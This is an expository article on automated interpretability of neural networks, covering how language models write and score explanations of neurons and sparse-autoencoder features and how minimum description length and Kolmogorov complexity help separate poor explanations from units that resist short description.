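# Telling a bad explanation from an indescribable phenomenon in neural network interpretability

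## How parts of a neural network are explained and scored

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a trained neural network track which properties of the input, and how those quantities lead to the output. Even a small language model contains hundreds of thousands of components, far more than people can inspect by hand. Since 2023 researchers have handed much of the inspection to other language models. One model writes a short description of a component, such as "the names of months", and a test then measures how well the description predicts what the component does. Many of these descriptions predict badly, either because the describing model missed something simple or because there was nothing simple to find, and it is hard to tell which.

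### Neurons, directions and features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a *neuron* in the model computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is a single number, called the neuron's *activation*.

An imaginary neuron might respond to the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it. On "We won't stop until morning", its activation would be about 8 at "stop" and close to 0 everywhere else. On "The bus will stop here", it would stay near 0 throughout. Real models contain similar neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which started this line of work, credits one of its co-authors with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the explanations tended to be too broad.

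The "don't stop" pattern might be spread over several neurons, each of which also responds to other things, so researchers also study *directions*. A direction is a list of weights $v_i$, one for each neuron in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum $\sum_i v_i x_i$ of the neurons' activations $x_i$. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest.

Somebody still has to find the useful directions, and the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a second, small network with one hidden layer, which learns to reproduce the activations of the first network while keeping most of its own hidden units at zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs that had several times more hidden units than inputs, of which fewer than 60 were typically active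 at once. In symbols, the SAE rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant and almost all the $f_i(x)$ are zero. Each hidden unit is a *feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million of them in GPT-4 and described features as "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable". The word "hope" belongs there, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and neither of those is the same as being easy to describe.

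Neurons, directions and features can all go through the same test, so it is convenient to call any of them a *unit*.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. More than three years later, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) called their procedure the dominant framework for this kind of work.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations.

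GPT-4, the *explainer*, received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. For the imaginary neuron, a good explanation would be "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

Next, the *simulator*, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and some text, but not the true activations, and predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 70% probability to 8 and 30% to 6, the simulated activation is 7.4.

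The score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) writes it out for an explanation $E$ and a set of held-out text; with $a_t$ for the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ for the simulated one, it comes to

$$\text{Score}(E) = \frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}},$$

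where the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that the simulation is no use as a linear guide to the real thing. Only the pattern counts, so a simulator that guesses 4 wherever the truth is 8 loses nothing if it is consistent about it.

The table shows the whole calculation on six tokens, with made-up numbers, for a good explanation, a bad one, and one that is merely too broad.

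| | Please | don't | stop | at | this | stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "polite requests" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.77 |

The true activations average 2, so their deviations from the average are −2, −1, 6, −1, −2 and 0, and their squared deviations add up to 46. For the good explanation, the simulated activations average 1.5 and their squared deviations add up to 67.5. The numerator is 6 × 9 = 54, and dividing it by the square root of 46 × 67.5 gives 0.97.

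In the last row of the table, the explanation "the word 'stop'" scores 0.77 even though it is wrong about this neuron. Without the sentence's final word, the broad and precise explanations would make identical predictions and get the same score. EleutherAI, the research group behind the less compute-intensive scores described below, uses nearly the same example to argue that correlation is biased toward recall (catching most of the text that activates the unit) and gives too little weight to precision (leaving out the text that doesn't).

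The choice of text therefore matters a great deal, and no choice is neutral. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a few random excerpts may contain no real activation to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the compromise that Bills and colleagues adopted, "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes random excerpts with excerpts that activate the neuron strongly. This gives higher scores than random text alone, but it also weights the test toward the neuron's strongest responses, where a simple explanation is most likely to hold.

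Correlation also doesn't show whether the explanation captures anything that GPT-2 XL uses. Bills and colleagues tested this more strictly with *ablation scoring*, which overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how much its next-token predictions change. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation. A perfect simulation changes nothing and scores 1, while one that does no better than the average scores 0. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run everywhere, so the team mostly relied on correlation after finding that it was a reasonable proxy.

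### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a guess for every token and an SAE can have millions of features. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less. They reasoned that a typical feature is off nearly all the time, so the main thing to predict is whether it is on. An explanation can therefore be used as a yes-or-no classifier.

In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and a few short passages, and marks each passage 1 if it should activate the feature and 0 if not. Given the explanation for the "don't stop" neuron, the model should mark "We won't stop until morning" 1 and "The bus will stop here" 0. It doesn't have to find the exact token that activates the feature.

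*Fuzzing* tests an explanation at the level of tokens. Some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. If "stop" is highlighted in "We won't stop until morning", the right answer is 1, and if "until" is highlighted, it is 0. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests but 0 on simulation, so scores from different tests can't be compared directly.

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of using Llama 70b, an open model, to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each. Detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676, and simulation $3,600 in its cheapest form or $18,700 when the model has to go token by token. They also had people rate 81 explanations against passages of text. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Detection and fuzzing have since become standard. Neuronpedia,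 a public site for browsing features, offers fuzzing as its *eleuther_fuzz* score, for instance.

Different tests can give the same explanation very different scores. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9b model, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to tell links from other text, whereas the simulator has to predict which part of the link the feature responds to, and the explanation doesn't specify that. Another feature, explained as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because the explanation named the right kind of word but was vague about where it had to occur.

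Some of the variation is noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the features fixed and changed other parts of the pipeline, such as the random choice of examples. On simulation and detection, the ten best features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable whatever they changed, even though it agrees well with human raters. The experiments covered two models and one scorer, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but they are reason enough not to rely heavily on a single score for one feature.

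A newer method explains a whole vector of activations rather than an individual unit. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one model writes a description of the vector. The description is scored by how much of the vector's variation can be reconstructed from it. The descriptions are informative by this measure, but they also include verifiably false claims about the input, and more training does not make these rarer. A good score is therefore evidence for the description as a whole, but some of its sentences can still be wrong.

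### The 2023 results and two ways to read them

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, 307,200 in total, and Bills and colleagues published an explanation and a score for every one. In OpenAI's own summary the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Scores fell in the later layers, and they fell sharply when the team tried the method on larger models. (Later work has changed the verdict on neurons considerably.)

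Lee and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample with a weaker simulator and got an average of about 0.12. Even the highest-scoring explanations seem unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues audited explanations for the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, treating each explanation as a set of predictions about when the neuron activates. Precision was 0.64, so roughly a third of the predicted activations did not happen.

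The OpenAI team gave two possible reasons for the low scores. The first is that the explainer was not yet good enough. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. They also rose with more capable explainer models, and GPT-4 still did worse than people, which suggests that better explanations were possible.

The other reading is that some neurons may have behaviour that is "impossible to describe succinctly", perhaps because a neuron responds to many unrelated things, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Lee and colleagues likewise thought that some neurons have no simple function and that the method misses the function of others.

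This evidence doesn't settle whether low scores reflect bad explanations or neurons that can't be described. When Lee and colleagues simplified how the excerpts were presented, GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose 30%, from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the same change made no significant difference, and the average stayed near 0.12. Perhaps GPT-4 had already found most of what could be found. It may also be that five excerpts were too few for any explainer, or that the simulator was too weak to make use of a better explanation.

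Bills and colleagues also tried explaining directions instead of individual neurons. They started from random directions in one layer and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. So the explainer could do well when given something describable, which is some evidence for the second reading. But the high average is partly a result of selecting directions that score well, and it doesn't show that the original neurons had no short description.

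A low detection score does not distinguish a bad explanation from a feature that is hard to describe, as two SAE features from Paulo and colleagues show. The first feature's explanation was about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", and its detection score was 0.54, barely above guessing. When the explainer was given the feature's strongest activations instead of a random sample, it wrote that the feature was about food, often leftovers, and the score rose to 0.89. The second feature had a detection score of 0.6. Activating it makes the model produce words related to reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it.

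The scores alone, 0.54 and 0.6, could not have shown which feature had a good description yet to be found. A low score has at least two possible causes. The explanation may be a poor account of something describable, or it may be a fair attempt at something that no short explanation fits. The question is what other evidence could distinguish these cases.

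## What it means for a description to be compact

Bills and colleagues suspected that some neurons are "impossible to describe succinctly". Testing this requires a measure of succinctness that accounts for more than word count. Whether 23 words are a lot for a neuron depends on how much of its activity they predict and how long a record of that activity would be without them. The usual solution is to add the number of bits in the explanation to the number needed to correct its mistakes.

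### The explanation and its corrections

This way of counting comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen first published in 1978. The principle is based on the fact that any regularity in data makes it possible to write the data in fewer symbols. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and a code that uses this imbalance can shorten it to about 7,200 bits.

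To choose between hypotheses about some data $D$, the simplest version of MDL picks the hypothesis $H$ with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis. $L(D \mid H)$ is the number it takes to write the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. If $H$ assigns probabilities to the data, this equals $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to write but leaves large deviations to list. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no deviations, but its coefficients use up the bits this saves. The total, $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$, is usually smallest for a curve between these two extremes.

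For a unit in a neural network, $H$ is the explanation and $D$ is the record of the unit's activations on some text. The reader uses the text and the explanation to predict where the unit fires, then needs a list of corrections to recover $D$. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that other codes are generally shorter than this two-part code, and that some never write out the hypothesis. In interpretability, though, people want to read the hypothesis, so it makes sense to accept a slightly longer total.

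### Counting the bits for one unit

Take a unit that fires on 1,000 tokens out of 1,000,000, and ignore how strongly it fires. Without an explanation, the reader needs a list of the firings. Picking out the right list among all possible lists of 1,000 tokens takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ bits},$$

or 11.4 bits per firing. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, derive the approximation behind such counts. For $n$ tokens of which a fraction $p$ fire, the cost is close to $n\,h(p)$, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy.

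We now add an explanation of 300 bits, which is a realistic size. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explanations of SAE features averaged between 22 and 24 words. At 13 bits per word, enough to choose from a vocabulary of 8,192 words, a 23-word explanation takes 299 bits.

Suppose the explanation flags 1,000 tokens and gets 800 of them right. The reader then needs to know which 200 of the flagged tokens were false alarms, which takes about 720 bits. The reader also needs the 200 firings that the explanation missed, and these could be anywhere among the other 999,000 tokens, so they take about 2,740 bits. The corrections come to about 3,460 bits and the total to 3,760, a third of the original list. (A few dozen bits for stating the counts themselves make no difference here.)

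A unit might instead respond to ten unrelated things, each of which takes 300 bits to describe. If the ten descriptions together are as accurate as the single rule was, the total is 3,000 + 3,460 = 6,460 bits, still less than 11,400. With 100 unrelated things, the descriptions alone take 30,000 bits, so a list of the firings would be shorter.

This changes with more text, because the list of firings and the list of corrections grow in proportion to the sample while the explanation stays the same length.

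| Explanation | Its length in bits | Total for 1 million tokens | Total for 100 million tokens | Saves bits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a list of firings | 0 | 11,400 | 1,140,000 | |
| One rule | 300 | 3,760 | 347,000 | 38,000 tokens |
| Ten triggers | 3,000 | 6,460 | 350,000 | 380,000 tokens |
| 100 triggers | 30,000 | 33,460 | 377,000 | 3.8 million tokens |

At this level of accuracy, a 300-bit trigger has to account for about 30 firings before it saves more bits than it takes to describe. With 100 triggers and a million tokens, each trigger accounts for only eight firings. A researcher would therefore conclude that this unit doesn't compress if they tested it on a million tokens, but that it does if they tested it on ten million.

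Low scores can therefore come from at least three situations. Some units follow a *short rule*, so a description of a few hundred bits removes most of the bits needed to record their firings, even if the explainer hasn't found that rule yet. Others follow a *long but structured list*, which may run to tens of thousands of bits, but each entry eventually saves more bits than it takes to write. Some units may have *no compression*, meaning that no description is shorter than the list of firings at the given sample size. More text helps distinguish the last two situations, because a list of triggers eventually stops growing.

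Given enough text, every unit's firings can be compressed, because the network itself is a finite description of all its units. The language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has 67 million parameters. At 16 bits each, these come to about 1.1 billion bits, and they reproduce the firings of any unit in the model without error. For a unit that fires once per thousand tokens, the parameters are a shorter description than a list of the firings once the sample exceeds about 94 billion tokens. But nobody would accept the weights as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the network's own step-by-step computation its "straightforward explanation". They rate it as accurate, consistent and falsifiable but not a good explanation, because it is no simpler than the original weights. Anyone who claims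 that a unit is incompressible therefore needs to specify a sample size or a limit on the description's length.

Saving bits is also much easier than explaining a unit well. Suppose a 300-bit explanation flags 1,000 tokens in the million and gets only 70 of them right. It still shortens the list of corrections by about 340 bits, for a net saving of about 40. The explanation must have some real connection to the unit, but it is far from satisfactory, because 93% of the tokens it flags are false alarms.

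### Why a few hundred bits are hard to measure

The figure of 300 bits depends on how the English text is encoded. In plain ASCII, which uses 7 bits per character, the same 23 words would take around 970 bits. Since the choice of code can triple an explanation's length, this raises the question of whether any measure of length is independent of such choices.

*Kolmogorov complexity* comes closest. Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s by replacing descriptions with computer programs. In a programming language $\varphi$, the complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

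$$K_\varphi(x) = \min\{|p| : \varphi(p) = x\}.$$

This still depends on the language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof turns a program in $U$ into one in $V$ by putting an interpreter for $U$, written in $V$, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$. In *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) describe the constant as the length of such an interpreter, written in Lisp for instance.

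Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively unique. He was surely right about a novel of that length, but an explanation of a unit is itself only hundreds of bits long, so the uncertainty is as large as the quantity being measured. Even hundreds of bits may be optimistic. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and greatly affect short strings. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the best code lengths for two-part codes, including codes built on transformers, also agree only up to an additive constant.

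Some conclusions depend less on the choice of language than others. In the example above, the single rule saved more than 7,600 bits on a million tokens. It would still save bits in a language that made it ten times as long, so we could still conclude that the unit compresses. But whether the unit has a description of under 300 bits depends on the language.

Another obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and proving that it is high for a particular string is mostly impossible too. Grünwald's practical answer is to replace the general-purpose language with a fixed, less expressive one, weak enough to allow a search for the shortest description but rich enough to capture the regularities one cares about. Some perfectly regular data will then look random because the language cannot express the pattern.

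### The attainable score

Once the language is fixed, it makes sense to ask how good an explanation of a given length could possibly be. The *attainable score* at length $\ell$ is

$$A(\ell) = \max\{\text{Score}(E) : L(E) \le \ell\},$$

the best score of any explanation $E$ that takes at most $\ell$ bits. It is a curve rather than a number, and it can only stay level or rise as $\ell$ grows. If an explainer writes 300 bits and scores 0.2 while $A(300)$ is 0.9, the explainer missed something. If $A(300)$ is 0.22, the explainer did about as well as anyone could, and the remaining 0.78 is down to the unit, the language and the limit on length. A unit is *irreducible relative to a language and a budget* if its curve stays below whatever score counts as adequate all the way up to that budget.

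Automated explainers cover very little of this curve. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* grouped features partly by its own interpretability score. The average score rose from 0.425 in one group to 0.862 in another, but the average explanation length fell only from 23.9 words to 22.1. Because explainers write about the same amount whether a feature is easy or hard to explain, the length of their explanations doesn't show how long a good description would have to be.

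Nor is there any general law about the shape of the curve. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a closely related function for a string $x$, now known as its structure function:

$$h_x(k) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le k\}.$$

Here the explanation is a set of strings $S$. A smaller set specifies $x$ more precisely, and the function gives the best fit available with $k$ bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, apart from some obvious constraints, every possible curve is the structure function of some data. It is therefore possible for the fit to stay nearly constant over thousands of bits and then improve all at once. Real units may well behave more regularly, but the theorem means that we can't safely extrapolate from poor scores at 300 bits to poor scores at 3,000.

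*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses a version of the curve that shows the total length of the model plus corrections for each limit on the model's length. That curve falls until a longer model would add at least as much length as it removes from the corrections, and then it stays flat. Scores have no such natural stopping point.

Researchers have measured parts of such a curve for image models, where a simple description language is available. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes. They explained each unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", built from 1,105 concepts that people had marked in a set of images. They scored each formula by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where the unit is strongly active and the formula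 is true, divided by the area where at least one holds.

The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and rose to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. Picking one of 1,105 concepts takes about 10 bits and picking one of three connectives takes 1.6, so a ten-concept formula takes roughly 115 bits to specify. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising past 30 concepts.

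These figures are lower bounds on the attainable score, because the search kept only the ten best formulas at each step and may have discarded the beginning of a better one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how much such a search misses. They calculated upper limits on how much any partial formula could still improve, which let them skip most formulas and still guarantee finding the best one. In the hardest setting, with 1,198 often overlapping concepts and formulas of up to three concepts, the guaranteed search took about 96 minutes per unit. They estimated that checking every formula would have taken 400 million hours.

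The usual search had returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. But the optimal formulas were barely better. In the first network, the average IoU for the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077, and in the third from 0.039 to 0.041. (La Rosa and Gilpin treat units below 0.04 as uninterpretable.) So for formulas of this length in this language, the search did not cause the low scores. Much higher scores would require longer formulas or different concepts.

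A formula's length has to count because making it longer is an easy way to raise its score, and a formula that keeps growing eventually becomes a list of the places where the unit happens to fire. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the maximum IoU would approach 1 if formulas could grow without limit, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also warns that lengthening the formula raises the score artificially.

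No search over English sentences is guaranteed to find the best explanation, so the curve is mostly unknown for the units of language models. Each scored explanation gives only a lower bound on the curve.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Description length can also help researchers decide which units to explain. They usually train SAEs to keep as few features active as possible, because they assume sparse features are easier to interpret. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue in *Interpretability as Compression* that researchers should minimise description length instead, and call the result an MDL-SAE.

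They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the feature activations $z$ for each token, and also, just once, the decoder that turns features back into activations. The description length is the sum of the two,

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}},$$

and the best SAE is the one with the smallest $DL$ among those whose reconstruction error stays below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. On a large dataset the first term dominates. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active on a token, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

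$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

because the friend needs to know which features are active as well as how strongly.

Describing a token's activations with a published GPT-2 SAE, which has 25,000 features with 65 active at a time, takes 1,405 bits at 7 bits per activation. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. The paper reports that this would take 13,993 bits, but its formula gives about 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, so the sparsest possible dictionary isn't the most compact one. The comparison somewhat favors the published SAE, since it captures only 93% of the variance while the two alternatives lose nothing.

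Compression alone would be a poor goal, since a zip file is compact and nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call *independent additivity*. The explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

If features can't be understood separately, a reader has to learn what each one means in combination with all the others, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. The features of an ordinary SAE can be understood separately because its decoder adds them up. The same is true of an SAE whose features form a tree, in which "bird" can only be active if "animal" is.

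Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and computed the description length of each. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active features learned something close to whole digits, as if they had memorised the examples. The description length was lowest in between, where the features looked like pen strokes that many digits share. The result is appealing, but it rests on one simple dataset and on how the features look.

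Minimising the number of active features and minimising description length can also lead to different features when two concepts overlap. Suppose concepts A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE can learn A and B, or it can learn three features that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-way split is always sparser, with 0.19 active features on average instead of 0.20 in this case. But it needs 0.954 bits per token, compared with 0.938 for the two-feature version. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, the three-way split needs far fewer bits, at 0.685 per token. Minimising description length therefore favours the split only when A and B occur together often enough.

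Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, always takes fewer bits than using separate features for birds and for other animals. But a sparsity penalty discourages this scheme because it makes two features active for every bird.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case in their framework of "explanatory virtues", the properties that make one explanation preferable to another. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of things an explanation refers to, *conciseness* is its length in bits given some background knowledge, and *complexity* is its Kolmogorov complexity. Sparsity is a form of parsimony, and MDL-SAEs replace it with conciseness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are "hard to vary", which they define as a local maximum of the log-probability of the data minus the complexity of the explanation. If both terms are in bits,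 this quantity is the negative of the two-part code length. They regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

A compact SAE also doesn't guarantee a compact explanation in words, because its dictionary could compress activations extremely well and still consist of features that nobody can describe. The friend learns from the 1,405 bits which features are active, but not what any of them means. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that interpreting the features is a further step.

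### Readers and missing words

Many people will object that bits don't measure understanding. The list of ten everyday triggers in the example above takes 3,000 bits and anyone can follow it, while a nested formula with several ANDs and NOTs may take 100 bits and confuse most readers. Independent additivity partly solves this by ruling out explanations that make sense only as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts are easy to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues, who break a network's weights into simple pieces rather than describing its units in English, raise the problem in a section titled "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

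The objection seems right that description length is a poor measure of whether people can use an explanation, which has to be tested on people. But penalizing length works well for preventing an explanation from earning a high score just by getting longer.

A simple concept looks complicated when the language has no word for it. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best three-concept formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". From the images, it was clearly responding to vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for them. Another unit's one-concept formula was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula listed pitches, courts and baseball fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17. In English, "sports fields, except football fields" covers most of it.

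Mu and Andreas examined 128 units and judged that 88 of them had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, even though the images did. Someone who saw only the formulas might have concluded that these units respond to several unrelated things.

The same can happen in English if a network has learned a concept that people have never named. Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional form for this, $K(x \mid z)$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $z$ as input. If $z$ is everything an English speaker knows, a unit for "sports fields" is simple and a unit for an unnamed concept is not. With different background knowledge, the unit for the unnamed concept could be the simpler one.

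One remedy is to add the missing word and count its definition as part of the description's length. Suppose it takes 300 bits to define a new concept and 15 bits to use the new word. Describing a single unit then takes 315 bits, slightly more than the 300 needed without the word, but describing ten units that involve the concept takes 450 bits instead of 3,000. If the definition were not counted, one could invent a word for each unit's exact behaviour and give every unit a one-word explanation. A unit can therefore look irreducible when studied alone but turn out to be simple once other units share its vocabulary.

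## Why an explanation can score badly

Suppose an explanation $E$ takes $\ell$ bits and scores 0.2 out of a possible 1. The attainable score $A(\ell)$, the best that any explanation of that length could reach, divides the missing 0.8 into two parts:

$$1 - \text{Score}(E) = [A(\ell) - \text{Score}(E)] + [1 - A(\ell)].$$

The first bracket is the part of the shortfall due to the explainer, which missed a better explanation of the same length. The second is the part due to the limit on what the description language can express at that length. Neither can be negative, and they add up to the whole shortfall.

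Researchers rarely know $A(\ell)$, but they can bound it from below by finding another explanation of the same length. If that explanation scores $s'$, then $A(\ell)$ is at least $s'$, so the first bracket is at least $s' - \text{Score}(E)$ and the second is at most $1 - s'$. For example, a second explanation of the SAE feature for food and leftovers raised its detection score from 0.54 to 0.89. If the two explanations are about equally long, the explainer accounts for at least 0.35 of the missing 0.46, and the language for at most 0.11.

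It is much harder to show that the second bracket is large. That requires an upper bound on $A(\ell)$, which means proving that no explanation of that length scores higher, and a failed search doesn't prove this. La Rosa and Gilpin have such a proof for short logical formulas about images. For the units in their first network where the usual search missed the best formula, the first bracket averaged 0.004 and the second 0.923. There is no comparable search for explanations in English, and the only upper bound anyone can state is 1. Repeated failures to find a good English explanation therefore don't show that none exists, although finding one would prove that an earlier explanation was bad.

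$A(\ell)$ depends on the text, the scorer and the choice of unit as well as the network, so even a proven upper bound on it would not describe the network alone. A simulator that predicts activations poorly from good explanations lowers the attainable score of every unit it tests. The best of twenty noisy scores is partly luck, so the winning explanation's score has to be confirmed on fresh text before it counts as a lower bound.

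### Unrepresentative text and top activations

An explanation based on one collection of text can look convincing and then fail on another, because an explainer can only describe the text it is given. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection seemed to have a different one. The same thing happened with weighted combinations of neurons. This is partly due to the geometry of BERT's internal representations, and partly because any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

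The text used for scoring can hide errors as well. Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that says "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what this explanation predicts is wrong. But Bills and colleagues scored explanations on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that the error will show up. This may be why their scores were such a poor guide to accuracy. Among 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the explanations caught only half of the text that activated the neuron, and the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1. (All 300 had high scores, which leaves little room for a correlation.)

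Image datasets have the same gaps. For one unit, the usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal formula that La Rosa and Gilpin found was "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two differ only for a scene that is both a ball pit and a dining room. The dataset has no such scene, so no score on it could show which formula is right.

Many explainers see only a unit's strongest activations, which is a more deliberate kind of selection. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much of a neuron's influence those activations account for. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. For each image $x$ they recorded the impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$, which averages its effects on the network's accuracy and on its loss. Then they sorted the images by how strongly they activated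 the neuron and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}.$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the image with the strongest activation and $|D|$ is the number of images. The top 100 images (0.2%) accounted for about 1.5% of the impact, the top 15 for 0.26%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 100 has seven or eight times the impact of an average one, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total.

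Neuron 136 activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and less strongly on images of dogs and similar animals. An explainer that sees only the top images will write "snow" and miss the animals. That explanation will score well on a test that uses similar images but badly on one that covers the whole range of activations.

Top activations can still be useful. The explainer produced a good explanation of the food feature only after it was given the strongest activations instead of a random sample. SAE features are also off most of the time, so their impact is probably more concentrated than that of the neurons in ResNet-50.

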